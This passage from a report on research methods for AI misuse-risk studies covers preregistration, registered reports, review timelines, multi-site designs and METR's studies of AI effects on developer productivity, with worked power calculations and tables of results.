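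STREAM offers a sensible way to handle the conflict between openness and security. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed something similar, in which advisory boards would review the security risks and different audiences would get different levels of detail.

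The same arrangement could cover whole studies. An institute could receive a list of every uplift trial a developer had started on a model, with the results, and state publicly how many remained unpublished and whether they were more alarming than the published ones. Readers would learn which way to adjust their estimates without seeing the dangerous details. The institute would still depend on the developer for a complete list, so the arrangement would work best with a legal duty to disclose every trial.

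## What does preregistration prevent, and what does it leave open?

A preregistration is a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, made before the researchers see the data. It can be public or sealed. Readers can use it to tell whether an analysis is **confirmatory**, meaning the team fixed it before seeing the data, or **exploratory**, meaning the team chose it afterwards. An exploratory result may well be true, but its p-value understates how easily chance could have produced it, because nobody knows which other analyses the team would have tried.

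A preregistered plan keeps the false-positive rate at the usual 5% if it settles every choice, but each choice it leaves open can raise the rate.

### What a useful plan contains

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps novices solve hacking challenges, and expects 20% of novices to succeed without it. The table compares a vague plan for this study with a precise one.

| Entry | Vague | Precise |
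|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Performance on hacking challenges | Share of participants who solve at least six of eight listed challenges within ten hours |
| Smallest effect of concern | A meaningful improvement | A rise of ten percentage points in that share |
| Sample size and stopping rule | About 500 people, or until the results are clear | 300 people per arm, with no comparison of the arms until the last one finishes |
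| Exclusions | We will remove low-quality participants | Nobody. People who leave early stay in their assigned arm and count as failures unless they had already solved six |
| Model version | A leading chatbot | One dated version with fixed settings. If the provider withdraws it, recruitment stops and the team analyses the people who used it |
| Scoring | Expert graders will assess the work | Two graders who do not know the arms use a fixed rubric, and a third settles disagreements |
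| Test | Appropriate statistical tests | Two-sided comparison of the two shares at the 0.05 threshold. The team rules out a ten-point rise only if the whole 90% interval is below it |

A team with the vague plan could drop its weakest participants, stop recruiting when the results looked favorable, and switch from pass rates to average scores, then truthfully report that it had followed its preregistration.

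Writing the precise version also makes a team check, before recruiting anyone, whether its entries are consistent with each other. With 300 people per arm, the study has about 81% power to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, and about a 92% chance of ruling out a rise that large if the chatbot makes no difference. With 55 per arm, about the median for the uplift studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, those figures fall to 23% and 37%.

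In a checklist, CSTAT (2025), a statistics centre at Michigan State University, asks researchers for similar detail about every analysis, including which participants it covers and which subgroups they will examine. It also asks them for the **estimand**, the exact quantity they aim to estimate. In an uplift trial, this could be the effect of having access to a chatbot or the effect of using it.

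The model version is the hardest entry to fix in advance, because companies release new models while trials are running. A member of the team behind Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted four frontier model launches during the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment as access to three companies' models, so the AI arm got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Defining the treatment by company is a sensible way to keep a trial current, but the result then applies to a changing mixture of models.

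*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) suggests a different rule for research that uses models to generate or classify data. Researchers refine their procedure on current models, then register the analysis and a list of eligible future models. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot have tuned the procedure to it. An uplift team could do the same, which would also let it test a new model. But it would have to keep several hundred recruits waiting for an uncertain release date, and the task might be too easy with the new model.

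Vaccaro wrote a preregistration template for experiments with AI models as subjects, and two of its entries would also suit human trials. One is the history of pilot testing, including how many prompts and models the team tried, because keeping the most favourable version can inflate the result. The other is a set of if-then rules for foreseeable problems, such as switching to easier questions if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

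### Does it work?

The most striking evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, which had to register their primary outcome, only 2 (8%) did.

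Other changes could also explain part of the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over those decades, so a new drug had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results. They also noted that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, close to half the later trials might have looked successful. This suggests that registration explains a good part of the drop, though a comparison of two periods cannot show how much.

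The evidence from psychology is mixed. Vaccaro cites early findings that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. In one such comparison, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. But researchers who preregister may also study different questions or use larger samples. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but their effects were not smaller and they were no less likely to report positive results.

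One possible reason is that many plans restrict researchers very little. Bakker and colleagues (2020) examined 106 preregistrations, half in a format that asked detailed questions and half in a format that left the content largely to the researchers. The detailed format ruled out more choices, but neither format ruled out all of them. The people who coded the plans agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time. Without a clear count, readers cannot tell whether the published article left out a hypothesis.

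Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had followed the plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analyses, the same choices that inflate false positives. Many of the changes may have been harmless or even improvements, but readers could not have judged that from the article alone.

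### A retracted success story

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, which seemed to show that reform worked. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and repeated each other's experiments, using large samples, preregistration and openly shared methods. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and that the effects barely shrank.

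*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments but not the analyses behind the headline claim about replicability, which the article said were also preregistered. The editors were also concerned that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had misstated what the project was originally designed to test. The researchers accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms.

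The retraction does not show that preregistration fails. The study could not have shown that it works, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without these practices. The retraction also shows how the word "preregistered" can mislead readers, since it applied to the parts of the project but not to its main conclusion.

### The record of the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began. They registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, the point at which analysts learn who was in which arm. They also registered in advance when an independent statistician would draw random numbers from a public source run by a US government agency, so outsiders can check that nobody rearranged the arms.

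The team made several changes along the way. On the second day, it added an easier standard for the warm-up task because too few participants were passing it and moving on to the main tasks. It relaxed a quantity requirement on another task before anyone submitted a sample. After the trial ended, but before unblinding, it cut the success threshold for one of the three core tasks to a fifth of the original. The team says it did this because it had been able to supply participants with only small volumes of a material. It set the new threshold to match what its own staff achieved.

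Lowering a threshold after the data are in keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% if the team picks the new threshold without seeing the arm labels, even though the change resembles the flexibility that preregistration is meant to prevent. This is because the labels are unrelated to the scores if AI access has no effect. The trial mixed samples from both arms before assessment, and only two coordinators, who had no part in the design, assessment or analysis, knew which arm participants were in. The change does affect what success means, since a completion rate of 5% or 7% now refers to an easier task.

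In its later plan, the team also replaced the z-test it had registered with Fisher's exact test. The z-test is an approximation that works poorly when few people succeed. The change was right for the primary outcome, which had nine successes in total, and did not affect the conclusion. It did matter for cell culture, a secondary outcome, where Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059 for everyone randomised and the z-test in its simplest form gives about 0.042 on the same counts. The z-test would have been adequate for cell culture, because 95 of the 153 participants succeeded, so a team that had already seen the results by arm could have justified keeping it and reported a significant benefit. Because Hong and colleagues made the change while blinded, readers have good reason to think that they did not choose the test for its result.

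### Which readings the plan allows

Hong and colleagues' plan specified the full analysis set for the main analysis and the per-protocol set for supporting analyses. The full analysis set contained all 153 people in their assigned arms, whether or not they kept attending. The per-protocol set contained the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early, as judged by a blinded committee.

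| Analysis | When the team fixed it | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone randomised | Outcome before the trial, test before unblinding | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (p = 0.76) | Main confirmatory result, null |
| Cell culture, everyone randomised | Before unblinding | 69% with AI, 55% without (p = 0.059) | Secondary result, null |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | Before unblinding | 80% with AI, 62.5% without (p = 0.025) | Supporting result, which cannot replace the one above |
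| Time to success in cell culture | Before unblinding, labelled exploratory | About six days sooner with AI (p = 0.02) | A hypothesis for the next trial |
| All five tasks pooled | After the results | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) | Exploratory estimate |

The two cell culture results differ by only 25 people. The per-protocol analysis leaves out 13 participants from the AI arm and 12 from the internet arm, of whom only two in each arm had succeeded. Leaving them out widened the gap between the arms from 14 to 17 percentage points, enough to lower the p-value below 0.05. Without the preregistered plan, readers could not know whether the team had picked the attendance rule to get that lower p-value. Because the plan exists, they can treat 0.059 as the result for this outcome and 0.025 as a hint that AI might help people who persist.

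Preregistration leaves open whether the planned analysis is strict enough. Hong and colleagues decided in advance not to correct for testing four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each task measures a distinct skill. If AI access had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19%. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither cell culture result would meet it. The tests were also one-sided. A two-sided test would double the p-value among regular attenders to about 0.05.

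In their discussion, Hong and colleagues write that "LLM access did improve cell culture performance", citing the shorter time and fewer attempts needed. Their preregistered plan does not support so firm a claim. The planned test of success rates found no significant difference, and the team had labelled the time analysis, among others, exploratory. They are more careful about progress through the steps of each task, which they call an exploratory finding. The preregistered measure of partial progress, an intermediate milestone in each task, showed no significant difference on any of the four main tasks.

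The distinction is less clear in the team's public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It reports the null result first, then gives a best estimate that the AI multiplied success by between 0.69 and 2.4. That range comes from a model the team built after seeing the results. The confirmatory interval for the same outcome, 0.24 to 2.62, extends much lower. The summary also describes a "positive trend" in which the AI arm did better on 16 of 17 steps, while the full article counts 21 of 22. Both counts favour AI, but the difference shows how much freedom remains in an analysis when nobody fixes its units beforehand.

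The conclusion that mid-2025 models added little danger is not confirmatory either, because Hong and colleagues did not plan a test of whether any help from the models was too small to matter. Readers who want such a test would have to choose the smallest effect that concerns them after already seeing the result.

### Forecasts made before the results

A prediction is also recorded in advance, so it shows what people believed before the results could influence them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people after the trial had begun but before the results were in. They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants would complete the core tasks. The table's last two columns are calculated from the median forecasts,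 so they are only a rough guide to the uplift that individual forecasters expected.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Trial result (95% interval) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The forecasts show that most respondents had expected AI to help, which makes it harder to claim after a null result that everyone knew novices would struggle in a laboratory. The trial's results are clearly inconsistent with the predicted 27% completion rate in the AI arm and the predicted gain of 15 percentage points. They are still consistent with the prediction that AI access would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Much of the surprise was about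 how hard the tasks were, and the trial is weaker evidence on whether forecasters were wrong about the proportional benefit of AI.

The ranking of the forecasters also depends on the measure used. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of the completion rates. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest ratio, which is the closest to the trial's. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

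Forecasts could be more useful before a trial starts. The trial had 90% power under the completion rates that Hong and colleagues assumed. Under the median forecast of 12% and 27% completion, a trial of the same size would have had about 76% power, and under the superforecasters' 8% and 16%, only about 45%. If the team had collected these predictions before recruiting, it would have had a reason to enlarge the trial or make the tasks easier. But forecasts alone are not a safe basis for choosing the sample size, since even the superforecasters were too optimistic about the AI arm. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science.

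Predictions can also show how much a result changes people's beliefs. Before learning the outcome, the median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The trial changed opinion slightly, which is about right for a single imprecise null result.

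Survey respondents also said how they would interpret possible future results. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it in a repeat with newer models, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Recording such answers in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later. A government could likewise state before a trial which results would lead it to ask for stronger safeguards. The estimates themselves deserve less trust, because forecasts of such a rare event are hard to check.

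### Objections

Some researchers worry that a plan will tie them to a poor analysis or discourage them from following up surprises. Vaccaro replies that they can depart from a plan if they disclose and justify the change, and can report any unexpected finding if they label it exploratory. The change of test in the trial by Hong and colleagues was one such justified departure. If-then rules can make these changes easier to trust. The team could have registered a rule to extend the trial by four weeks if fewer than 10% of all participants had completed the core tasks by week six. Nobody would have needed to compare the arms to apply that rule.

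A more troubling objection is that preregistration can give false assurance, because a team can try many versions of a study and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro proposes requiring a history of pilot tests and a signed statement that data collection has not begun, so that a dishonest team would have to lie on the record. The problem is more serious when studies cost less. Experiments on AI models can take seconds and cost pennies, so a team could run hundreds before registering one. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, according to METR, so nobody could secretly run it several times. Small internal trials with ten people per arm fall in between.

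Preregistration also does little to stop a developer from planning a study that is unlikely to find an effect. A company can register a trial with ten people per arm, follow its plan and still probably miss a substantial effect. If the plan stated the smallest effect that would be concerning and the study's chance of ruling it out, the weakness would be visible, but only to people who read the plan.

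Preregistration cannot fix a bad measure either. Hong and colleagues measured completed laboratory work, while Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on computer-based problems, and they got very different results. Preregistering either measure would not show which is closer to what a real attacker needs to do. Teams can depend less on one measure by registering several, along with a rule for combining them. Vaccaro suggests a similar approach for experiments on AI models, with rules such as pooling the results or reporting the worst case. The worst case is often more relevant to a decision about safeguards, provided the team has enough participants to measure each outcome well.

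## Would review before data collection work for AI risk studies?

A preregistered plan can be weak, and nobody outside the team has to read it before the study begins. It also doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. A **registered report** addresses both problems because a journal reviews the article's question and methods before data collection and agrees to publish it whatever the result. Psychology journals began offering the format in 2013. For AI risk studies, the main obstacles are that review takes time and that some protocols are too sensitive for ordinary reviewers to see.

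### How a registered report works

*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the four steps of the process in detail. The team first submits its question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, so reviewers can find flaws while there is still time to fix them. Some journals require 90% statistical power. Chambers and Tzavella also advise reviewers to check that a team hoping to show there is no effect has planned a suitable method, such as equivalence testing.

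If the plan is good enough, the journal gives **acceptance in principle**. It commits to publishing the final article whether or not the results support the hypotheses, as long as the team follows the plan and draws conclusions that fit the evidence. This reduces publication bias, because the journal decides before anyone knows the result. It also gives researchers a reason to write up null results, which most of the TESS researchers who got them never did.

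The team then collects its data, usually after registering the approved plan publicly or under a temporary embargo. Any later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. This gives the team less freedom in its analysis than preregistration alone, which lets it change the plan without asking anyone.

In the second stage, reviewers check whether the team followed the plan and whether the conclusions are justified. They cannot reopen the debate about methods or reject the article because of its results. The team can add analyses that weren't in the plan if it labels them as exploratory. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that undisclosed changes are easier to spot than with preregistration alone, because reviewers see both the plan and the finished article.

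A journal can still reject a study that fails quality checks set in advance. A team running an uplift study could specify, for example, how many people in the AI arm must actually use the model. The checks must be independent of the main outcome, so that nobody can use them to suppress an unwelcome result.

First-stage reviewers would probably have asked OpenAI to name a main outcome before its GPT-4 study, which would have avoided much of the later argument about statistical corrections. But they might not have prevented the main weakness of the trial by Hong and colleagues, since most outside forecasters shared the team's optimism about how many people would succeed.

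### Do registered reports reduce bias?

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports in psychology and 96% of ordinary articles, according to Pick, Takola and colleagues in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives the sample sizes as 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. With these samples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 40 to 64 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

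However, the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Chambers and Tzavella suggest researchers may use registered reports for riskier ideas, since they can publish even if the ideas fail. Only about half of the hypotheses in published registered reports come from original studies, and researchers may choose to replicate findings they already doubt.

Riskier hypotheses cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every first hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true and every study had 90% power, honest reporting would support only about 90% of them. The actual figure is 96%, and the excess would be larger if power were lower. Some null results must therefore have gone unpublished or become positive through flexible analysis. At the same power, registered reports would reach their figure of 44% if about 46% of their hypotheses were true. That is plausible, so riskier hypotheses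 may help explain why the figure is so low.

Pick and colleagues find the evidence for registered reports clearer than the evidence for preregistration alone. They point out that some studies crediting preregistration with smaller effects, including Schäfer and Schwarz's, counted registered reports as preregistered studies. But Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effects in registered reports (0.18) and other preregistered studies (0.22), so combining the two may not explain their result.

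Registered reports also seem to be more rigorous. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles on 19 criteria. The raters judged the methods before reading the results. Registered reports had higher average ratings on every criterion, with large advantages in the rigour of the methods and analysis. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports no clear difference in novelty and creativity.

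Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly answers the objection that careful researchers choose the format. Those researchers could still have reserved the format for their best-planned studies. The Center for Open Science promotes registered reports, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The registered report format doesn't guarantee a precise plan. Chambers and Tzavella cite analyses that found some reports too vague for readers to identify the hypotheses. In 2018, only half of the 70 journals examined required authors to make the approved plan public. By the time Chambers and Tzavella wrote, 87% of a larger group of journals did.

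More recent evidence is thin. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review presented at a Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science conference in June 2026, found limited evidence of potential benefits and called for more research on the review process itself. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* is a randomised test of a narrower policy. When reviewers request new data or analyses, journals randomly assign manuscripts to one of the project's arms. In one arm, authors submit a plan for the extra work and can get acceptance in principle before doing it. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts, of which five had a final decision, too few to measure an effect. The project also does not test review before the original study.

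### Review can outlast the model

First-stage review normally takes two to three months (Weinstein, Nguyen and Chambers, 2020, *We were surprised to see that their loneliness, depression and anxiety did not increase*). METR notes that AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned deployment. A company that submitted a new protocol when its model was ready would probably release the model before the trial could start. Ethics approval can add to the delay, because the journal and the ethics committee may each insist on approving the exact protocol.

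A late result can still be useful. METR's article proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run on each model. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. The article limits this proposal to release decisions a company can reverse. A company cannot take back a model that people can download, so the trial needs to come before the release.

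An existing variant, **results-blind review**, avoids the delay. The team completes its study and then submits the question and methods without the results. At least 13 journals had adopted this format when Chambers and Tzavella wrote. A company could run a trial before release and still have a journal commit to publishing it without seeing the results. But reviewers would be too late to improve the design. The team could also have tried many analyses before submitting, a problem that preregistration would reduce.

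### Rapid review during the pandemic

In March 2020, the journal *Royal Society Open Science* invited registered reports on COVID-19 and aimed to complete the first round of review within seven days, according to the Royal Society's *Urgent call for Registered Reports on coronavirus* (2020). Reviewers agreed to respond within 48 hours. By May, first-stage review was taking just over a week in total, not counting the time researchers spent on revisions.

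The first of these reports appeared that month. Weinstein and Nguyen had followed about 800 people in the US and UK who lived alone, and were surprised to find that loneliness, depression and anxiety did not increase in the early weeks of the crisis. The journal had reviewed and published this null result within about two months of its call.

Chambers and Dunn (2022) report that the journal received 19 proposals in two and a half years and accepted 15 in principle, about ten of which were published. Median review time across both stages was 28 days, compared with about 125 for the journal's ordinary articles. They also announced that the journal would start winding down the rapid service.

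The scheme shows that careful review can be fast, but it depended on nearly 1,000 volunteers during an emergency. Uplift research has far fewer specialists, and some would have conflicts of interest. Paskov and colleagues approached only 53 experts for their interviews. A small paid panel is therefore more realistic than another volunteer network, and it could include statisticians from other fields to check the sample size, outcomes and tests.

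Chambers and Tzavella also proposed scheduled review, in which a team sends a short outline and the editor books reviewers for a fixed date, perhaps six weeks later. The team writes the full protocol in the meantime. This could suit AI companies, which can often estimate when a model will be ready.

### One protocol for successive models

A team could avoid waiting by getting a protocol approved before the model exists, then using it for each new release. Two proposals come close to this. Chambers and Tzavella suggest "rolling" acceptance, in which reviewers follow a project online and approve each update. METR's article raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

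Combining them would require a protocol that fixes the tasks, scoring, sample size and analysis, and sets a rule for choosing the next model. Otherwise, a change of model might be too large for an editor to approve as a minor amendment. SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for medical AI trial protocols, is a precedent. It requires a plan for handling model updates, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

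The team would need a new comparison arm each time, because search engines and people's skills change. If it compared this year's AI users with last year's internet users, it could mistake those changes for an effect of the model. METR's article describes adding another model to a trial as straightforward, because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if people in the AI arm can choose among several models, but measuring each model separately requires an arm for each. Testing two models together would still require fewer participants than running separate trials, because both models could share a comparison arm. With 300 people per arm, the team would need 900 participants instead of 1,200.

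Testing many models produces more false alarms, just as testing many outcomes does. The protocol should therefore specify how the team will respond to a single positive result, for example by adding temporary safeguards and repeating the trial.

Approval should also expire, because tasks can leak into the data companies use to train models or become so easy that most people succeed without AI. A protocol could require a new review if, say, more than half of the comparison group passes.

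### Protocols that cannot be public

A journal can embargo an approved protocol, but its reviewers still have to read it, and the final article includes the methods. *Royal Society Open Science* also publishes the reviews. This disclosure is acceptable for most studies of persuasion or software development, but a protocol for a biology trial might reveal which steps specialists consider the hardest or most important.

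In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that national AI institutes, such as those in the US and UK, host a secure preregistration service with access-controlled storage and independent review of methods before data collection. Legitimate auditors could inspect a plan without making it public. The institutes would also keep secure registries of evaluation results and combine data from different developers to detect trends. The proposal leaves open how long review would take and what would happen if a team ignored the reviewers.

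The proposal also has no equivalent of acceptance in principle, so a developer could pass the review, get an alarming result and keep it secret. An institute could prevent this by requiring developers to publish a summary of the result as a condition of approval. Institutes also commission trials themselves, as the UK's did with RAND's cyber trial, so another body should review those.

### A timetable for one study

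The table shows estimates of how soon each route would produce a result after a developer finishes a model. The estimates assume the team has already written its protocol and recruited participants, and that decision-makers see the results before the final article comes out. The short trial is a written planning exercise that takes two weeks, including grading. The laboratory trial takes 12 weeks, with eight for sessions and four for scoring and analysis. The estimate for rapid review allows one week for reviewers and one for revisions. The four weeks for an institute's review is a guess.

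| Route | Status | Review before the trial | Short trial result | Laboratory trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary registered report | Exists | 9–13 weeks | Week 11–15 | Week 21–25 |
| Rapid review | Used for COVID-19; wind-down announced in 2022 | 2 weeks | Week 4 | Week 14 |
| Institute review of a new protocol | Proposed | 4 weeks | Week 6 | Week 16 |
| Approved protocol reused | Proposed | None for each new model | Week 2 | Week 12 |
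| Results-blind review | Exists | None | Week 2 | Week 12 |

Only a short trial could inform a release decision within a few weeks, and it would need rapid review, a protocol that was already approved, or review after the trial. The laboratory trial would be too late even without review. If new models came six weeks apart, as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did, a result in week 12 could arrive after two newer models had been released.

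It is therefore best to review both kinds of protocol before any particular model is ready, so that neither developers nor institutes have to give up independent review to save time. A developer could then run the short trial before each release, and an institute could run the laboratory trial twice a year to check whether the short trials are missing anything.

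## What do repeated and multi-site studies add?

Even a well-planned trial usually happens only once, with one team and whoever signed up. The result may depend on the team, the participants or the setting, and the only way to find out is to repeat the trial elsewhere. In a **multi-site design**, several teams run the same protocol in different places and pool the results. This adds participants and lets researchers measure how much the effect varies by place and team.

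### One site or five

Suppose AI access improves scores by 0.5 standard deviations on average across all the laboratories that could run a trial, but the effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.2. It might vary because some laboratories have more helpful staff or attract more capable volunteers. A confidence interval from a single laboratory accounts for chance differences between participants, but not for differences between laboratories.

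With n people per arm in total, spread evenly over k sites, the standard error for the general effect is:

standard error = √(2/n + τ²/k)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the effect across sites. For 150 people in two equal arms, differences between participants alone give a standard error of 0.16. Allowing for differences between sites raises it to 0.26 if everyone is at one site, but only to 0.19 with 30 people at each of five sites. If the researchers knew τ, their power to detect the average effect would be about 49% with one site and 77% with five.

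Recruiting more people at the same site does not solve the problem. Even 1,500 participants at one site would leave a standard error of 0.21, slightly larger than the standard error with 150 people across five sites.

Five small sites are too few to measure how much the effect varies between sites. With 15 people per arm at each site, a standard test would detect a τ (the standard deviation of the true effect across sites) of 0.2 only about 12% of the time. Missing this variation matters for misuse because a model can help far more in some places than it does on average. In this example, roughly one laboratory in 40 would have a true effect of 0.9 or more.

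### Many Labs 2

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) used this design to repeat 28 published psychology findings, following protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and the researchers tested each finding in about half of the samples.

Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated, meaning the pooled result was significant and in the original direction. This replication rate is close to those in the SCORE programme. The median effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

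*Many Labs 2* gives little support to the common claim that findings fail to replicate because the new participants or setting were different. Only one of the 28 effects had a τ (the standard deviation of the true effect across samples) above 0.2, and eight others had values around 0.1. Most of the effects that varied noticeably were large. Effects close to zero overall were generally close to zero everywhere, and it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory.

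If AI uplift varied as little as most of these effects, extra sites would add little precision. With a τ of 0.1, spreading 150 people over five sites instead of one would cut the standard error from 0.19 to 0.17. A team with a fixed budget might do better to recruit more people at one site.

Uplift probably varies more than the effects in *Many Labs 2*, which came mostly from short, standardised tasks. A participant in an uplift trial may work for weeks with local equipment and staff, and people differ in how well they use AI. Larger effects also tended to vary more in *Many Labs 2*. If the same is true of uplift, the most worrying results may be the least uniform. An uplift team should therefore measure the variation before assuming it is small.

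### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Few studies in AI research have been repeated. The closest to a repeated trial is METR's work on software developers, which began with *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who already worked on large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

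Across 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

Assigning tasks rather than people to the two conditions is efficient because each developer serves as their own comparison. But 246 tasks from 16 people are not equivalent to 246 people. If AI helps some developers and hinders others, the average effect depends on which 16 took part, and adding more tasks from the same people wouldn't change that.

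Suppose the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the average effect for developers in general would then be roughly 11 points, compared with 8 if the effect were the same for everyone. Ten times as many tasks from the same 16 developers would reduce it to 8 points, and no number of tasks could bring it below 7.5. Ten times as many developers, each doing the same number of tasks, would reduce it to 3.5.

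In a later version of their article, Becker and colleagues argue that grouping the data by developer is not necessarily required, because they did not choose the developers at random and they assigned AI access by task. They add that grouping is appropriate if the 16 developers are treated as a random sample. The right method therefore depends on whether the claim is about these developers' tasks or about experienced developers in general. The interval can be narrower for the first claim, but most readers want to know about the second. In the article's checks, grouping by developer gave similar results, though resampling both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

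In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the public data with a method designed for small numbers of people. The estimate was still a 19% slowdown, but the interval ran from −0.2% to 41.6%, so it just included no effect. In simulated studies of 16 workers whose responses to AI varied, intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore borderline under some reasonable methods, though this reanalysis deserves limited weight because it is a single-author preprint prepared with substantial help from an AI model.

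Results for subgroups are far more fragile. Becker and colleagues first reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the study, had worked faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. A second developer later corrected their reported experience to more than 50 hours. Adding that developer's tasks changed the group's estimate from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero.

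The share of developers whom AI slowed down, 75%, is also less informative than it looks, because individual estimates based on about 15 tasks per person are very noisy. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about 30% of them would still have appeared, by chance, to be as fast or faster with AI.

### METR's second study

METR (2026) reports on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It was much larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original study.

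| Study and group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. But the change between studies, from +19% to −18%, is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) if the estimates are treated as independent. Something probably changed, although it is unclear from these numbers whether it was the tools, the developers' skill with them, the choice of tasks, or which of the original developers came back.

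METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to the size of the speedup. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

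More problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

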